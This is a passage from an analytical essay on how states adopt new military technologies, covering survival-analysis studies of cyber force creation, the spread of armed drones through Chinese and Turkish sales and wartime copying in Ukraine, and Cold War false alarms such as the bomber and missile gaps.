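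Blessing mainly argues that the size of the armed forces shapes how they adopt cyber forces. His coefficients imply that having 10% more soldiers raises the hazard of setting up a first cyber force by about 9%. He also simulated two armed forces that differed only in size. After ten years, the one with 750,000 soldiers had about a 50% chance of having introduced a cyber force, compared with about 5% for the one with 40,000.

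Once both militaries have a cyber force, however, the smaller one tends to reach full implementation first. In the simulation, about 13 years after introduction, it becomes the more likely of the two to do so. Large armed forces have more branches that want a share of the new mission, and they tend to reorganise their cyber force several times before giving it independence. Size, the factor that most helps a military to start early, therefore does little to help it finish and may hold it back.

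Military spending and latent capacity matter too. A 10% rise in military spending per soldier raises the hazard of creating a first cyber force by about 4% and the hazard of moving into the expansion stage by about 16%. Blessing measured latent capacity with an index of internet access, secure servers, high-technology exports, scientific papers and patents. A one-point increase in this index roughly triples the hazard of both creating a first cyber force and going from a first unit straight to a full command.

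Democracies also moved faster. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 democracy index goes with a hazard about 44% higher, although Blessing's further checks suggest that this holds only for the first step. Craig found no effect of democracy. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, because it can make dictatorships look like late adopters.

Blessing's evidence on threat is much thinner. He counted the armed conflicts in which each state was taking part. One model pools all the moves between stages, and there the coefficient on the number of conflicts is 0.577, which is significant only at the weak 10% level. In the model that treats each move separately, it is 0.238, with a standard error of 0.344. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient turns it into a hazard ratio, the number by which one more conflict multiplies the hazard:

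| Model | Hazard ratio for one more conflict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All moves pooled | 1.78 | 0.92 to 3.44 |
| Each move separate | 1.27 | 0.65 to 2.49 |

The second result is not statistically significant, but conflict may still have an effect. For a state with a 2% yearly hazard, which would typically wait 33 years, the data are consistent with one more conflict shortening the wait to 13 years or lengthening it to 51. Blessing also measured the intensity of the conflicts, which had no significant effect in either model.

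He also could not test whether conflict leads to an earlier start without speeding up the later stages. There were so few moves between stages that the model could produce an answer only if he assumed that conflict had the same effect on every move.

A count of conflicts is also a poor measure of fear. A country that sends soldiers to fight insurgents on another continent scores higher than Taiwan, which has lived for decades under threat from a much stronger neighbour without fighting a war.

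### Help from allies

States that face similar cyber threats often do not build similar forces. This is one reason Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that threats alone can't explain which states start building them and when. She proposes that alliances explain this better, and her survival analysis of start dates from 2000 to 2018 supports this.

Kostyuk argues that an ally with cyber forces gains from helping a partner that has none. Allied armed forces share networks and secrets, so a hacker who gets into the weakest member's computers may reach everyone else's. The partner welcomes the help because it is cheaper than learning alone. It may also invest in cyber forces to show that it is contributing its share, so that its allies won't abandon it in a conventional war.

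This last motive is a kind of fear, but not fear of a rival's lead, since a government could act on it even if the enemy had no cyber unit. It could also explain Craig's results. States with many rivals have more reason to seek allies. If those allies provide training and expertise, states with more rivals would be more likely to have a cyber force, even if the rivals' own cyber forces made no difference. Craig's models have no variable for alliances, so this explanation is a guess.

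Alliances seem to matter for policy documents as well. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, examined when countries adopted their first national cybersecurity strategy. Of the 160 countries studied, 17 had done so by the end of 2010, and another 80 followed in the next eight years. They compared three possible causes: large cyber campaigns against the country, membership of international organisations and alliances, and a shared culture and language. They found membership, particularly of alliances, the most plausible cause.

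A strategy is much easier to produce than a working force, and with outside help a government can draft one quickly. In 2014 the Organization of American States helped Jamaica's government draft its first strategy at a two-day event in Kingston.

As with arms sales, shared enemies make the effect of allies hard to isolate. If Poland sets up a cyber force a few years after the United States does, the Americans may have helped, or both countries may have been worried about Russia. The best evidence of an ally's influence would be training and advice that it gave a country before that country decided to create a cyber force.

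### Which came first, the attack or the rival's lead?

A state may set up a cyber force because someone has attacked it, rather than because a rival is ahead. Craig's study of the 95 victims offers some support for this. Countries created a cyber unit in 9.8% of the country-years in which they had suffered an attack within the previous three years (19 of 194), compared with 3.1% of the other country-years (32 of 1,041).

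States were thus about three times as likely to create a cyber unit after an attack. But 32 of the 51 units appeared without a known recent attack, so attacks can't be the main trigger unless many stayed secret. The simple count also doesn't adjust for the passage of time. In Craig's fuller models, recent attacks were statistically significant when he measured skill by scientific papers but not when he used Olympiad medals.

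**The United States** had no rival to catch up with when it began building cyber forces. In 1997 a Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver exposed serious weaknesses in military networks. In February 1998 real intruders used similar weaknesses to break into the Pentagon's computers, in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. According to Blessing, the two events left the Pentagon asking who was in charge. By the end of 1998 it had its first cyber force.

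The first step therefore followed an attack and came less than a year after the break-in. The rest took nearly two decades. In Blessing's account, much of the competition was among the American armed services. They hurried to create their own cyber units to claim a share of future budgets, and they backed a plan to put the new task force under a logistics agency partly to keep it from the Air Force. When the task force's commander gained the right to be told about plans for cyberattacks, the services redefined their plans so that they wouldn't have to tell him.

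In 2008 malicious software from an infected flash drive spread into classified US military networks. William Lynn, as deputy defence secretary, later blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the episode a turning point. The Pentagon ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in 2009, and the command began work in 2010. It became independent of its parent command only after a presidential order in August 2017, and all 133 of its planned teams were fully operational in May 2018. Attacks seem to have started two bursts of activity, but the whole process still took about ten years.

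**Estonia** had a hostile neighbour, Russia, which had a cyber force long before Estonia did. In Blessing's data, Russia already had one by 2000. In April 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers for about three weeks. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The method was crude and didn't require an advanced military unit.

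Estonia published a national cybersecurity strategy in 2008, the same year NATO's cyber defence centre opened in Tallinn. A volunteer cyber unit was operating by 2011. The armed forces got their own Cyber Command only in August 2018, eleven years after the attack and at about the time the American command reached full strength.

Russia's lead alone had not produced this burst of activity, which supports the idea that the attack triggered it. But Estonia had proposed the NATO centre in 2004, three years before the attack, so some officials were already worried. Kirisci and Haskologlu, citing Kostyuk's work, report that Estonia invested in cyber defence because it feared that its major NATO allies might not help enough if someone attacked its networks.

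**Iran** is harder to judge. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Both countries had cyber forces long before then, and both were bitter enemies of Iran. Iran set up a military cyber defence command around the end of 2010 and a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in 2012. Later that year, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco and disrupted the websites of American banks.

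The timing suggests that being attacked mattered more than being behind. But Stuxnet was also the first public proof that a computer program could destroy industrial machinery. Iran's leaders may have known that the Americans and Israelis had hackers without realising how far ahead those hackers were. If so, the attack led Iran to build up its cyber forces partly by making its leaders afraid of falling further behind, and a study that records only the date of the attack could not separate the effect of that fear from the effect of being attacked.

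Iran also had a domestic reason to act. The government's opponents organised online during the mass protests of 2009, and it wanted more control over the internet. A group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army was already hijacking websites that December, half a year before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Some of what looks like a response to a foreign attack may therefore have been a response to the protests.

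Stuxnet may also have alarmed governments that had no quarrel with Iran's enemies. Craig suggests it could explain why so many countries published cybersecurity strategies after 2010. That would be a demonstration effect rather than a reaction to a rival. Kostyuk and Sidorova's explanation could account for the same trend, since international organisations were offering more help with writing strategies just as the worm became famous.

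In the American and Estonian cases, officials moved within about a year of an attack but needed more than a decade to build a full command. Ukraine has had stronger reasons to hurry than either. Hackers linked to Russia cut the power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Within days of the invasion, the government called for volunteers to join an "IT Army" that attacked Russian websites. But *Unpacking Ukraine's Future Cyber and Space Forces*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Ukraine as still trying to combine its scattered cyber operations into a single military service. Bureaucracy and the demands of fighting a war made this harder.

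## Drones: threat, suppliers and the example of war

Around 2011, armed drones became much easier for some governments to buy, while little changed for others. This difference lets researchers try to separate a government's desire for a weapon from its ability to get one. There was no comparable change for cyber forces.

The word "drone" covers very different machines, and a state can adopt one type early and another late. A medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone, such as the American Predator or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, can fly for a day or so, fire guided weapons and return to base. A loitering munition circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, often costing a few hundred dollars, that a soldier steers through video goggles.

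### Who wants drones and who gets the best ones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of military drones and used it to compare two explanations, states' interests and their capacity. They found that countries facing security threats, including territorial disputes and terrorism, were more likely to seek drones. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

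The study links threat to wanting any drone, and capacity to obtaining an advanced one. These are different outcomes, so the study doesn't follow one process from start to finish. It also doesn't show that fear of falling behind makes states want drones. As with guided bombs, a government fighting an armed group isn't trying to catch up with it, and a state with a disputed border can use a surveillance drone whether or not its neighbour has one.

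Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each had its own reasons. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) describe one autocratic motive in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and a ruler with drones has fewer soldiers to persuade. A dictator who buys drones for this purpose is acting out of fear of his own people rather than fear of a rival state.

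### A new seller

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. By March 2025 Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted 48 states operating armed MALE drones. If we assume that there were about 193 states throughout, these counts imply the following hazard rates:

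| Period | New states with armed drones | Yearly hazard | Years until half of states would have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2010 | 3 | 0.09% | Over 700 |
| 2011–2019 | 18 | 1.1% | 63 |
| 2020–March 2025 | About 27 | 3.3% | 21 |

The last row is rough because the two counts define armed drones differently. Even so, the hazard seems to have risen more than tenfold after 2010 and then roughly tripled. Fear of rivals is unlikely to have grown that much.

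American export rules had kept most buyers out of the market. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, members generally avoid exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. When governments set up the regime in 1987, drones mostly served as targets for missile tests and flew one way, so the rules treated them like missiles. China is not a member, and says its export models fall just below the limits. It also places fewer conditions on how buyers use its drones. According to Majalla's reprint of the 2020 article, 11 of the 18 new owners from 2011 to 2019 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies. The United States exported armed drones only to France.

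In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used data for 1994 to 2019 to test how this new seller affected the adoption of armed drones. Up to 2010, democracies and nondemocracies did not differ significantly in their chance of pursuing or obtaining them. From 2011, nondemocracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The researchers attribute this change to a *supply shock*, a sudden change in how easily buyers can get something.

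Their argument depends on the shock having been lopsided. If drones had simply become more useful, or the world more frightening, democracies and dictatorships should both have bought more. One way to write this is

log h = a + bN + cP + dNP

where h is the yearly hazard, N is 1 for a nondemocracy and P is 1 after 2010. Anything that raised demand everywhere goes into c. The coefficient d captures only what changed for nondemocracies and not for democracies. With invented hazards:

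| | Before 2011 | After 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 0.2% | 0.4% | × 2 |
| Nondemocracies | 0.2% | 3.2% | × 16 |

The worldwide rise accounts for a doubling. Nondemocracies have a further factor of eight, and a supplier that sold mainly to them could explain that part. These figures are invented, but the factor of eight matches a real result. According to Majalla's reprint, nondemocracies were over eight times as likely as democracies to get armed drones in 2011–2019.

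The comparison's weak point is that China began to sell drones in 2011, the same year that uprisings overthrew the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Civil wars followed in several Arab countries. These events may have made autocrats much keener on drones, and no comparison of this kind could separate that effect from the effect of Chinese supply. But most of the new owners bought their drones from China, which suggests that supply mattered. Without China, frightened autocrats would have had to build their own drones or find another seller.

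In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the missile rules to make exports of slower drones easier, and by then Turkey was selling to democracies as well as dictatorships. If access caused the gap in adoption between the two kinds of regime, that gap should have narrowed. The new operators that Drone Wars UK listed in 2025 are consistent with this, since they included Italy, Romania and Albania as well as Rwanda, but half a dozen countries are a small sample.

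Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann also found that states seeking more status were more likely to *pursue* armed drones. This supports the argument that states buy weapons for prestige, at least as an explanation of the decision to start. It also means some states in the data would have wanted drones even if no rival had owned one.

### Counting deals and counting drones

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 633 drone transfers between 1995 and September 2023, including gifts and leases. From 2018 onwards, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%.

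Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey was the largest supplier by 2021. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought the Turkish TB2. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise to good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to its short delivery times. Faster delivery shortens the time between a government's decision to buy drones and its first equipped unit, whatever its reason for buying.

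Counting drones instead of deals gives quite a different result, because a government that buys six TB2s and one that receives hundreds of one-way attack drones can each appear as a single deal. The United States and Iran together accounted for 86% of the world's military drone exports over the past few years, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Turkey has therefore done most to create new owners of reusable armed drones, while the largest shipments have gone to Ukraine and Russia, which were already at war.

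The trade has kept growing. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* says that manufacturers now make and export armed drones and missiles at much higher rates than before, because of current wars and because states want to refill or enlarge their stocks. Yıldırım's *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı* (November 2026) reported that one Turkish company, Skydagger, had exported one-way attack drones to more than 30 countries. Turkish exports of all major arms also grew, and were 122% higher in 2021–25 than in the previous five years, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Iran's rose by 395%, from a very low base, and 73% of them went to Russia.

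In Africa, drones have spread much faster than other weapons. *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,959 military drones, with the first purchases dating from 1980. African states bought 1,054 of them in 2020 or later. Sub-Saharan imports of all major arms rose by only 13% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and North Africa's fell sharply. A general increase in fear should have raised demand for armoured vehicles and aircraft too. Governments seem to have wanted drones in particular, probably because they were cheap, useful against rebels and easy to get.

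Access also matters for non-state armed groups. *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption* examined 998 such groups between 1995 and 2019 and found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of starting a drone programme. Groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to have one. Other groups can provide parts, training and lessons from their own mistakes, much as an ally can for a state.

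### Thirty years of waiting for a demonstration

Loitering munitions first appeared in the late 1980s. One of the earliest was Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar signals and crashes into whatever is sending them. Israel sold it to several countries, including China and Turkey, but according to CNAS, such weapons drew no significant international interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020.

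That war, over Nagorno-Karabakh, lasted 44 days. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions to destroy tanks, artillery and Soviet-era air defences, and its videos of the strikes spread around the world. Most of the governments that then became interested in these weapons had no quarrel with Azerbaijan. They had learned that the weapons worked against a regular army, which is a demonstration effect. Some may also have begun to worry about what their own rivals would buy, but showing this would require evidence that countries with hostile neighbours reacted more than others.

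In four days of fighting in April 2016, Azerbaijan used an Israeli Harop loitering munition to hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven people. Armenia could see that its bitter enemy was ahead in this weapon, and it had more than four years to respond before the 2020 war. It made some drones of its own, mostly for reconnaissance, but entered the war far behind. Its largest recent purchase was four Su-30SM fighters from Russia, which it didn't use in the war and which the prime minister later admitted had come without missiles.

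Azerbaijan had oil money and an economy more than three times the size of Armenia's. Armenia also depended on Russia for most of its weapons, and Russia then had few armed drones even for itself. The case shows that a rival's lead doesn't reliably produce a quick response, even after the rival has used it to kill people. But it isn't clear how much the 2016 strike frightened Armenia's leaders, so the case can't show what would have happened if they had been thoroughly alarmed.

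Others shared their complacency. In 2016 Horowitz and colleagues expected the drones of that time to have little effect on wars between states, because they flew low and slow and air defences could shoot them down, though swarms, stealth or greater speed might later change this. CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Horowitz, writing with Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz, saw recent Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a turning point. On 1 June that year, Ukraine had attacked Russian airbases with more than 100 drones smuggled into the country over several months. According to SIPRI (2026), the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

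A government can't fear falling behind in a weapon that it doesn't think matters. Doubt about the value of loitering munitions seems to have held back their adoption for most of their history, and wars did much more to overcome that doubt than a rival's purchases did.

### Israel and the Predator

Israel's first drones date from the fighting along the Suez Canal between 1968 and 1970. Ashkenazi recounts in *The Future of UAVs* that a soldier stationed there, who flew radio-controlled aircraft as a hobby, attached a camera to one and sent it over the Egyptian lines. Israel also bought American Firebee drones and used them in the 1973 war. It then began full-scale development of its own drones.

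In 1973 Israel lost about a hundred aircraft fighting Egypt and Syria, which had many Soviet surface-to-air missiles but no lead in drones. A drone could find the missile batteries, or trick their crews into switching on their radars, without risking a pilot. Israel took about nine years to turn the lesson of those losses into a well-practised method. In June 1982 it used drones as decoys and scouts in an attack on Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and destroyed most of them within hours.

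The United States had already used drones on a much larger scale. Its reconnaissance drones flew more than 3,000 missions during the Vietnam War, but the Air Force lost interest afterwards. The US Navy became interested again after Syrian air defences shot down two of its aircraft over Lebanon in December 1983. It bought drones from Israel and had the Pioneer, an Israeli design, in service by 1986. Israel was ahead in drones, but it was a friendly country and willing to sell them, which helped the Navy get them quickly.

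The Predator is an even clearer example of a state hurrying without a rival to catch up with. The Pentagon started the programme in January 1994, and by July 1995 the aircraft was flying surveillance missions over Bosnia, with cameras but no weapons. In mid-2000 General John Jumper, who commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft in the United States, pushed to arm it. That autumn an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan filmed a tall man in white whom American officials believed to be Osama bin Laden, but they had no quick way to strike him.

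In February 2001 engineers fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator in flight. Officials were still arguing in early September about whether the CIA or the Air Force should pay for the armed version and give the order to fire. On 7 October, less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September, a Predator carried out its first missile strike in Afghanistan.

The armed drone was first used in combat about 16 months after the push for it began. No other state had anything like it, and al-Qaeda had no aircraft of its own. But the threat from al-Qaeda gave the Air Force a reason to arm the drone, and the attack ended the arguments over money and responsibility. The speed also depended on existing technology, since the Predator was already flying and the Army had used Hellfire missiles since the 1980s.

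Equipping the force took longer. In 2007 the Air Force could keep only about a dozen armed drone patrols in the air around the clock, although American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were asking for many more. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2008 that getting the service to send more surveillance aircraft was "like pulling teeth". In his account, the main obstacle was that the Air Force preferred to train pilots for fighter jets. By 2011 it could keep about 50 patrols in the air.

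### Copying under fire

The Russian and Ukrainian armed forces have since adopted drones faster than any before them. Vladimir Putin said Russia's forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine made about 2.2 million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Most of these drones are small and last for only one flight. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but Russia's tenfold increase in a year is plausible for a machine that a workshop can assemble from commercial parts.

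Russia first used the Iranian Shahed-136, a long-range one-way attack drone, in September 2022. By the middle of 2023 it was assembling its own version at a factory in Tatarstan, and in 2025 Ukrainian intelligence put output at about 2,700 a month. Iran had sold Russia the design and helped set up production, so Russia avoided most of the trial and error that makes stolen blueprints less useful.

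The two sides have also copied each other. The dates below are approximate, because both keep secrets and a new device may be in use at the front for weeks before anyone films it.

| Innovation | First side to use it | When the other side followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones in regular use | Ukraine, second half of 2022 | First half of 2023 | 6 to 9 months |
| Drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop | Russia, spring 2024 | Around the start of 2025 | 9 to 12 months |
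| Drones that pour burning thermite onto trenches | Ukraine, early September 2024 | Later that month | Weeks |
| A separate branch of the armed forces for drones | Ukraine, June 2024 | November 2025 | 17 months |

The easiest thing to copy took weeks and the new organisation took longest, as adoption-capacity theory would predict. But these four examples can't show how long adoption typically takes, because they include only things both sides adopted and leave out the failures. In 2024 Russian soldiers were still complaining that they had nothing equal to the heavy bomber drones Ukraine had used against them since 2022.

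The two sides countered each other's drones as well as copying them. CNAS (2024) describes both trying defences ranging from wire nets to drones that attack other drones, and using tracking software to find and kill the operators. It judges electronic jamming the most effective defence, which helps to explain why both armies wanted fibre-optic drones so badly once Russia had shown that they worked.

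Ukraine's own history suggests that these few months are a poor measure of how quickly frightened states copy their rivals. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and then fought in eastern Ukraine, where its drones found targets for artillery. From then on Ukraine had a hostile neighbour with an obvious lead in military drones, but it received its first six TB2s only in 2019 and first fired a weapon from one in October 2021. After the full-scale invasion in February 2022, changes that had taken years began to take months.

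The rival and its lead were the same before and after the invasion, but other conditions had changed. Soldiers could take apart crashed enemy drones and find out within days whether their own versions worked. The government waived import duties on parts and allowed drone makers a profit of up to 25%. Allies sent money and equipment. Commercial drones had also improved since 2014, so the war doesn't account for all of the progress. But a government that fears a rival in peacetime has no crashed enemy drones to study and can't test its designs daily in combat.

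Both armies also depended on Chinese companies, which supplied most of the motors, cameras and batteries in their small drones. If China had cut off one army completely in 2022, that army would have been just as desperate, but its drone production would almost certainly have grown more slowly.

### When threat and supply pull apart

Most new owners of armed drones had both a threat and a willing seller, so they reveal little about which mattered more. Countries with only one of the two are more useful:

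| Country | Threat | Access to armed drones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014 | China was willing to sell | First announced strike in December 2015, after 18 months |
| Turkey | War with Kurdish militants since 1984 | The United States would not sell | National drone programme from 2004, first strike in 2016 |
| Maldives | No armed enemy | Turkey was willing to sell | First drones in March 2024, four months after a new government took office |

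Turkey's case suggests that a threatened country can acquire drones even when foreign suppliers won't sell them, but slowly. Turkey had a long war and a capable aircraft industry, and still needed about 12 years to develop and use an armed drone. It wasn't fully cut off from foreign suppliers either, since early TB2 drones used Canadian cameras and Austrian engines. Iran, cut off from Western arms since 1979, also built its own drones and was flying simple ones over Iraqi lines in the mid-1980s. Both countries later became major exporters, so a refusal to sell can eventually increase the supply for other buyers.

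Countries under threat adopted drones much faster where a seller was available. Iraq used a Chinese drone to strike Islamic State fighters in Ramadi, which "shocked" a former American fighter pilot quoted in The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also turned to China after the United States declined to supply them. They later bought drones from Turkey.

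China's willingness to sell drones shortened the wait for a first unit in Iraq and Jordan, but did much less to help them make full use of the drones. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese drones fully fit to fly. Jordan, which had also bought Chinese drones after an American refusal, put its six up for sale the same year.

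The Maldives wanted its TB2s to patrol a huge area of ocean, and had just asked the Indian troops who operated its patrol aircraft to leave. Supply can evidently speed up adoption without a rival to fear, but only if the state has some reason to buy. By Drone Wars UK's count, about three-quarters of the world's states still had no armed MALE drones in 2025, even though Turkey and China were selling them to almost anyone who could pay.

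India is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a rival's lead sets the pace of adoption. Pakistan carried out its first drone strike in September 2015, and China was already exporting armed drones. India was richer than Pakistan and hostile to both countries, but it couldn't buy from China, and Turkey was close to Pakistan. India's own attempt at a large drone fell short of what its armed forces wanted. It signed a contract for 31 American MQ-9Bs only in October 2024, with deliveries due to start in 2029. But in June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Himalayas, and by that November the Indian navy was flying two unarmed American drones leased from the manufacturer.

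## Evidence on fear itself: mistaken alarms and survey experiments

A rival's real lead in a weapon frightens a government, but it also proves that the weapon works and gives engineers something to copy. False alarms help to separate these effects. If the lead didn't exist, any faster adoption it seemed to cause must have come from belief in the lead, or from people who found that belief useful.

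These false alarms are still not clean experiments. Governments make such mistakes about enemies, so general hostility is always present too. The rival has usually done something real, such as testing one missile, that makes the mistake easy. The famous false alarms are also the ones that led to huge programmes, so they can show that fear can speed up fielding, but not how often it does.

### The German atomic bomb

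Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. Fear of a German bomb had started the American programme, but the work went slowly for almost two years.

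Better physics sped up the American bomb effort. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain who also feared a German bomb, calculated that a bomb would need pounds of the isotope uranium-235 rather than tons. A British government committee concluded in July 1941 that one could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt ordered a much bigger effort that October, and in 1942 the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, which tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. American officials had reason to fear a German bomb in 1939, but by 1941 they also thought that someone could build one in time to use it in the war.

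The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, since Germany had excellent physicists and its own uranium project from 1939. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The Germans never built a working reactor, yet they thought they were ahead of everyone else. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists, several of whom at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. Germany didn't fear falling behind and didn't hurry, although it was also short of materials and under heavy bombing.

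In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because the German threat that had justified it was gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany's surrender in May 1945. By then the project could continue without the fear that had started it, because the United States was still fighting Japan and the project's managers would have to justify a bill of about $2 billion to Congress.

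### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Soviet jet bombers known as Bisons. The Soviet air force had apparently flown some of the same aircraft past twice. American analysts were soon projecting that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers by 1960. They made a similar mistake about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) a few years later:

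| Soviet weapon | When US intelligence made the forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in 1960 | Mid-1950s | Up to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| ICBMs in 1961 or 1962 | August 1958 | 500 | About 4 ready to launch in September 1961 |

In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and the planned output of B-52 bombers rose to 20 a month. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that July and did not find the expected bomber fleet. In 1957 the Pentagon cut the rate to 15 a month.

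The B-52 had first flown in 1952 and entered service in June 1955, two weeks before the air show. The alarm therefore affected how many B-52s the Air Force bought and how fast, but not when the first unit got them. The naval scare of 1909 similarly led Britain to build more dreadnoughts. By the end of 1960 the United States had more than 500 B-52s, and the Soviet Union was far behind.

### Sputnik and three missiles

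The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Many Americans concluded that a "missile gap" was opening. The United States already had several long-range missiles in development, including Atlas and the submarine-launched Polaris, and soon approved another, Minuteman. The schedules of Atlas, Polaris and Minuteman allow a rough comparison of plans before the alarm with what happened after it:

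| Missile | Date planned before Sputnik | First on alert or patrol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Spring 1959 | Autumn 1959 | About six months later |
| Polaris | 1963 to 1965, depending on the plan | November 1960 | Two to four years sooner |
| Minuteman | No approved date | October 1962 | Unknown |

Atlas arrived late even though the number of planned squadrons rose from four to thirteen. Its development had accelerated most before Sputnik. In 1953 the Air Force did not expect a working Atlas for about another decade. Then hydrogen bombs became light enough for a smaller missile to carry, and powerful enough that it didn't need to be very accurate. A panel under the mathematician John von Neumann, worried about Soviet progress, recommended a much faster programme in February 1954, and in September 1955 Eisenhower gave Atlas the highest national priority. The programme therefore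 had first claim on money and people for two years before Sputnik, and more alarm could not prevent the test explosions that delayed it.

The **Polaris** schedule left more room for saving time. The Navy took an attack submarine that was already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a 130-foot section for 16 missiles. It also accepted a first missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500. These shortcuts were possible because much of the preparation was complete when Sputnik brought money and permission to take risks. Nuclear submarines were already at sea, chemists had developed better solid fuels, and the physicist Edward Teller had predicted in 1956 that warheads would soon be light enough. In 1955 the Navy had also set up a special office for the missile that could bypass its ordinary bureaucracy.

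Air Force engineers had studied large solid-fuel missiles for several years before the Pentagon approved Minuteman in February 1958. Early plans called for deployment in 1962 or 1963, and the first missile went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The alarm probably helped the programme to start, but nobody can say how many months it saved because there is no earlier schedule to compare.

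Fear seems to have saved the most time when the technology was almost ready but the project lacked priority. It made no visible difference to the first delivery of a project that already had the highest government priority.

The United States, though supposedly behind, also put its first ICBM on alert slightly before the Soviet Union did. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

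The American missile programmes did not then slow down, as they should have if fear of a rival's lead had been all that drove them. Bomber production had slowed after the U-2 flights, but the missile programmes continued until the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country had bought more than it needed because officials in 1961 could not be sure what the Soviet Union would build. Officials who know that a rival is behind today can still fear what it may do in five years. Factories, bases and congressional districts also depended on the missiles by then.

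### Did the alarm cause the programmes or sell them?

The armed services' estimates of the missile gap matched their interests suspiciously closely. In August 1960 the services and the CIA had much the same evidence about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, expected 200, the CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50.

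Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy, Democratic senators who all sought the presidency in 1960, also used the missile gap to attack Eisenhower. Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs and doubted that the gap was real. He rejected most of the roughly $44 billion in new spending that an advisory panel recommended after Sputnik, but in January 1958 he asked Congress for more than $1 billion extra, much of it for missiles and warning systems.

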